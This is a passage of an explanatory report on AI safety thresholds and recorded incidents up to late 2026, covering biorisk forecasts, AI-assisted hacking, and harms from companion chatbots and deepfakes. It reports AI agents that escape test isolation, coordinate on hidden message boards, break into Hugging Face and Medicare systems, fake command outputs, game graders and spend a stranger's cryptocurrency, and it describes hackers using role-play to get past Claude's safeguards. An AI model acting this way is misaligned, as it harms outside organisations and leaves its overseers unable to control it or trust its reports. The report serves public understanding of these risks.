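There have always been reasons besides these trials to take biology seriously. A contagious disease could kill a huge number of people, and nobody could recall it once it was released. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof may be too late. The METR article, whose author helped produce the weak laboratory result, still recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Using safeguards early also gives companies time to reduce false alarms, in which a model refuses an innocent scientific question.

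The argument is strongest for open models, which a company can't recall. With a model that runs on the company's own computers, a few months of slightly higher risk may be tolerable.

Parry and colleagues roughly quantified the danger by asking forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned Active Site's results. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it, their estimate rose to 0.7%.

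If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. If it killed 10 million, it would mean 40,000. Either figure could justify substantial spending on prevention. But the middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so someone could easily cite an expert's forecast to justify a much larger or smaller effort.

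These forecasters responded to evidence, contrary to the common complaint that no evidence could ever weaken arguments from precaution. Of the 65 who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The changes were small, which is reasonable after one trial of one kind of attacker.

One better objection is that a lack of skill evidently isn't the only thing stopping people from carrying out biological attacks. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attempts in history, and the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and medicine every year.

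Researchers complained that the biological restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026. A filter that slows vaccine research could itself lead to deaths, though nobody has estimated how many.

The largest problem with arguing from precaution is that it doesn't show which dangers should come first. It supports preparing for an attack that AI makes easier, but it also supports preparing for a loss of control and for other disasters that companies don't test for. The trials make it reasonable to keep biological weapons among the dangers to prepare for, but they weren't designed to compare biology with the others, so it's hard to say how high a priority it should be.

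### Testing models while cutting defences

Precaution also doesn't imply that testing chatbots is the best response. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority of things that should be done" about biological risk have nothing to do with AI. One widely supported measure is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening would work against an attacker whether the plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a university education.

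The American government has handled DNA screening badly. Biden's 2023 order on AI required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked that order and told officials to produce a revised screening policy by August 2025 that would also cover privately funded researchers. A year after the deadline, the policy still hadn't appeared, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening.

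The same report describes large staff losses. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity. Former officials said the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The administration also removed everyone from the White House pandemic office, though it revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It closed a health security unit in the National Security Council as well. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. Biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly, and the administration proposed further cuts.

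A White House official replied that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate despite the number of people working on it, and that the administration was strengthening it. The official didn't address the questions about staff. By August there were signs of renewed interest, including briefings on biological risks that OpenAI gave to the White House and half a dozen agencies.

In June 2025, American officials told their AI institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity, while the White House was losing the people who would have had to act on the results. If the severity of the threat had been driving government policy, spending on defences should have risen along with the warnings. General cuts and a change of government explain much of this mismatch, and companies can't hire federal staff or write screening rules. But it still suggests that biology's high place in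 AI safety reflects what companies can do to a model more than what would best protect the public from disease.

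## Which harms have occurred: records of incidents

No known attacker has used AI in a biological attack, so the evidence about that danger comes from trials and forecasts. The other two scenarios on the companies' list now have recorded incidents. By late 2026, state-backed hackers had used AI agents against companies and governments, and AI companies' own agents had broken into systems nobody had told them to access. Chatbots and image generators had also harmed people in ways most safety frameworks never covered.

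### Hackers who delegate the work

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in about a month. The agent got into company networks, stole data and wrote customised ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. This is close to the misuse scenario, because the agent did work that the criminal probably couldn't have done alone.

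In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

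The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, measured by effort, but people chose the targets and decided what to steal.

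The case is weaker evidence of uplift than the extortion case. A state-backed group already has skilled hackers, and this one relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download, so it might have broken into the same places more slowly without AI. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it named none of the victims, so outsiders can't easily check the account. The company gains something from publishing such a story, since it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence, but it also had to admit that simple role-play had got past its safeguards.

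In September 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*. A public index of malware research links the report to 37 group labels. This is not a count of attacks, because a label may cover one person or a large gang, and some of the groups may not be hacking groups.

Measured ability rose over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, models would complete tasks eight times as long after a year. In 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises and could complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. A simulation may lack the alarms and alert staff of a well-defended company, so there is good reason to compare such results with real events.

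According to CSIS, AI has caused harm in computing sooner than in other fields because an attacker can do everything online and because developers train models heavily on code, where it is easy to check whether an answer works. These conditions help defenders too. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

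Companies' tests therefore match what people have done more closely for cyberattacks than for the other two scenarios. The two 2025 cases still caused far less damage than the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's framework treats as severe.

### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been measuring its models' hacking ability without the usual filters, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. A research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible.

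OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in a shared software store. They also found a way through the store to the internet. In early July the company repaired some of the flaws, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its tests. Within days, agents had set up a new message board. They then got into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had left exposed online. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. An OpenAI team had seen part of this behaviour in late May, but the people who led the July repairs did not understand how significant it was.

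The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found a way to cheat, but they kept going because they had read online that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

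METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked command outputs, though the fakes they saw were tests that anyone would notice. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so they did not assess the company's safeguards.

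The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not escaped. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. A third broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the account it had reached as unrelated to the exercise. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic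 contacted them.

These mistakes happened during hacking tests, but other agents broke rules while doing office work. OpenAI began publishing cases in September under a new disclosure policy, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October there were 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access, and the model grading the research marked some of the resulting answers as correct. This matters because training strengthens whatever behaviour the grader rewards. In another case, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

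### Eighty-three days to an email

The best-documented case started with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

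OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the Australian agency at an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The framework OpenAI published in May had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but OpenAI couldn't report this breach until it had found it.

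The agent does not seem to have harmed any patients. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he believed no personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The political effect was larger. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The Australian government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

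### How close this came to autonomous replication

The 2026 cases include parts of the scenario for which ARC tested GPT-4 in 2023.

| Part of the 2023 scenario | What agents did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Get out of a restricted environment | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software flaw nobody had known about |
| Gain computing power | They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers |
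| Gain money and accounts | They used other people's login details, and one agent spent a stranger's cryptocurrency |
| Copy its own weights to another machine | The outside investigators reported nothing of this kind |
| Resist being shut down | They set up a new message board after losing the first; the investigators reported no fight against shutdown |

The largest difference is that the research model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers, although the agents' commands ran on other organisations' servers. The company was able to deactivate the model. A model that had copied itself elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

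The models' motive also differed from the one in more dramatic versions of the scenario. Axios concluded that the models in both companies' cases were trying to complete their assigned tests and had no independent goals. That is mostly reassuring, though OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and login details for the group to use. People who worry about loss of control have long argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire such things, and the July agents are a real, if minor, example.

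Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control are capability, propensity and opportunity. In February 2026 they thought that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment after a researcher told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). That was evidence of capability only. In July, OpenAI's agents got out without being told to, which is evidence of propensity. Their test had weak isolation and no filters, which gave them the opportunity. All three conditions were partly present inside one company for a few days.

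The cases also show a weakness in the companies' lists. Anthropic and OpenAI had both withdrawn their thresholds for autonomous replication before these incidents, and the remaining thresholds mostly describe what a model can do in tests. The agents at Hugging Face did their damage during such a test. They were also more capable as a group than individually, because they pooled discoveries from tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

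### Harms that had no threshold

Two teenagers' deaths brought the risks of companion chatbots to public attention. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Their families sued, and OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. As with the espionage campaign, the cases are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

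The number of people at risk is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each group. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, and some of these people may have got useful help from it.

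OpenAI tested GPT-4 for self-harm advice before releasing it in 2023, but such a test doesn't show what happens when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night for months. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it had no specific test for flattery, and its other results looked good. It withdrew the update within days. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the company for training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, and argues that GPT-4o continued to contribute to suicides and unhealthy dependence after the withdrawal. The post is opinion and offers no controlled evidence. Its explanation resembles the one for the Hugging Face break-in, because in both cases training may have rewarded a score that was a poor substitute for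 what the company wanted.

In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set it runs before a release. OpenAI also searches past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and uses other models to judge whether ChatGPT behaved badly. It searches only conversations from users whose settings allow it.

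Sexual deepfakes spread faster. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear. xAI, which makes Grok, had a safety framework by then, but Jackson and colleagues note that its thresholds covered only CBRN weapons. Other companies had tested for this problem much earlier. OpenAI checked DALL-E 3 for sexual images before releasing it in 2023, though not as part of its safety framework.

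In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to aid fraud by writing personalised phishing messages. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Most companies dealt with fraud through their usage rules. Meta's 2025 framework, however, defined its cyber thresholds by outcomes, and Jackson and colleagues list large-scale fraud among those outcomes.

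Political campaigns also began to use AI widely without disclosing it. Fortune reported that by 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterm elections made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. Some of the AI use was harmless, such as footage of a generic street. The count doesn't show whether the videos changed any votes, which the persuasion experiments address more directly. Google DeepMind has tracked harmful manipulation since September 2025, but its threshold covers large changes in belief, not missing labels.

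### Who decides what counts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. By mid-2026 it had more than 1,300 incidents. Each event counts once, regardless of its severity or the number of reports about it, so a wrongful arrest, an offensive chatbot reply and a fatal car crash are one incident each.

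The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories automatically. It classes an event as an incident if harm has occurred and AI played a pivotal part in it, and as a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes the deletion as an incident because users lost their files. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records a company's warning about its own future products. Anyone who adds incidents and hazards together therefore counts some predictions of danger as evidence of it. An AI system writes the explanations for these labels, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views.

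A collection of incidents can grow faster even when its scope is narrower. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, such as citations to rulings that don't exist. In one week of 2026, the collection grew by 35 cases. Courts publish their decisions and false citations are easy to verify, so this minor harm has one of the most reliable records. Both testing and incident records favour dangers that are easy to assess, but those dangers differ between the two.

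Counts from the companies vary just as much with the definition. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that it had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. In the same week, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (quoted in Parekh, 2026). All three numbers can be right, because the first counts published case studies, the second counts organisations that received a warning, and the third counts episodes that may turn out to be trivial.

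### What never gets recorded

Incident records show little about the harms that safeguards prevent. If a filter blocks a request from someone who wants a weapon, nobody learns whether that person would have succeeded, so the best-protected dangers can look the least real. The records can also miss spying, because spies try to leave no trace. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, although Claude wasn't trying to hide. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no company has a log to search later.

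Companies also decide what to publish. In September 2026 outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI published its disclosure policy later that month. The rise in reported cases that autumn therefore reflects, at least in part, new openness and a search through old logs, so it doesn't show that agents were behaving worse in September than in May.

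The law fills only some of these gaps. Under the European code of practice, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to regulators, not the public, and that agents filling a disused wiki fit none of the categories. In the United States, two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during structured testing, so the bill might not have required OpenAI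 to report it.

News coverage distorts the databases in a different way. An agent that hacks a national health service makes headlines around the world, but a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice about their medicines doesn't, even if it does more harm. Deaths that follow long conversations with a chatbot usually become public only when a family sues.

Even a perfect incident record gives little information about the probability of rare catastrophes. If the chance of a major AI-enabled biological attack had been 0.3% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the chance of seeing none by December 2026 would be about 99%. At 3% a year, it would still be about 89%. The absence of such attacks is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. It is stronger evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because at 50% a year the chance of seeing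 none would be only about 7%.

### Two ways to read the record

Critics of the companies' priorities can point out that the harms with the most victims so far are largely ones for which the companies had set no thresholds. Grok could produce millions of sexualised images while its maker's framework had thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people before OpenAI routinely tested it for emotional reliance. On this view, companies prepared for hypothetical terrorists while teenagers were already being harmed, and a few thresholds for everyday harms would have made someone responsible for noticing them sooner.

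Defenders reply that safety frameworks exist for disasters too severe to learn about by experience. Product teams can observe a common harm, fix it and check whether the fix worked, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, but nobody can undo an epidemic that way. In 2019, a count of deaths from new viruses over the previous five years would have given little indication that COVID-19 would soon kill millions.

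The defence is a convincing reason to have frameworks for rare disasters, but a weaker excuse for slow work on common harms. The flattering update was quick to fix because its behaviour was obvious within days. Emotional dependence took much longer to notice, and by then some of the damage was permanent. The defence also doesn't show which rare disasters should come first.

Some predictions in the early lists came true years later, when criminals and states used AI for hacking and agents got out of restricted environments. People inside OpenAI had also foreseen much of the everyday harm, since the company's 2023 list of twelve risk areas included overreliance, harmful content and disinformation. But OpenAI never set thresholds for overreliance or harmful content, and it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.
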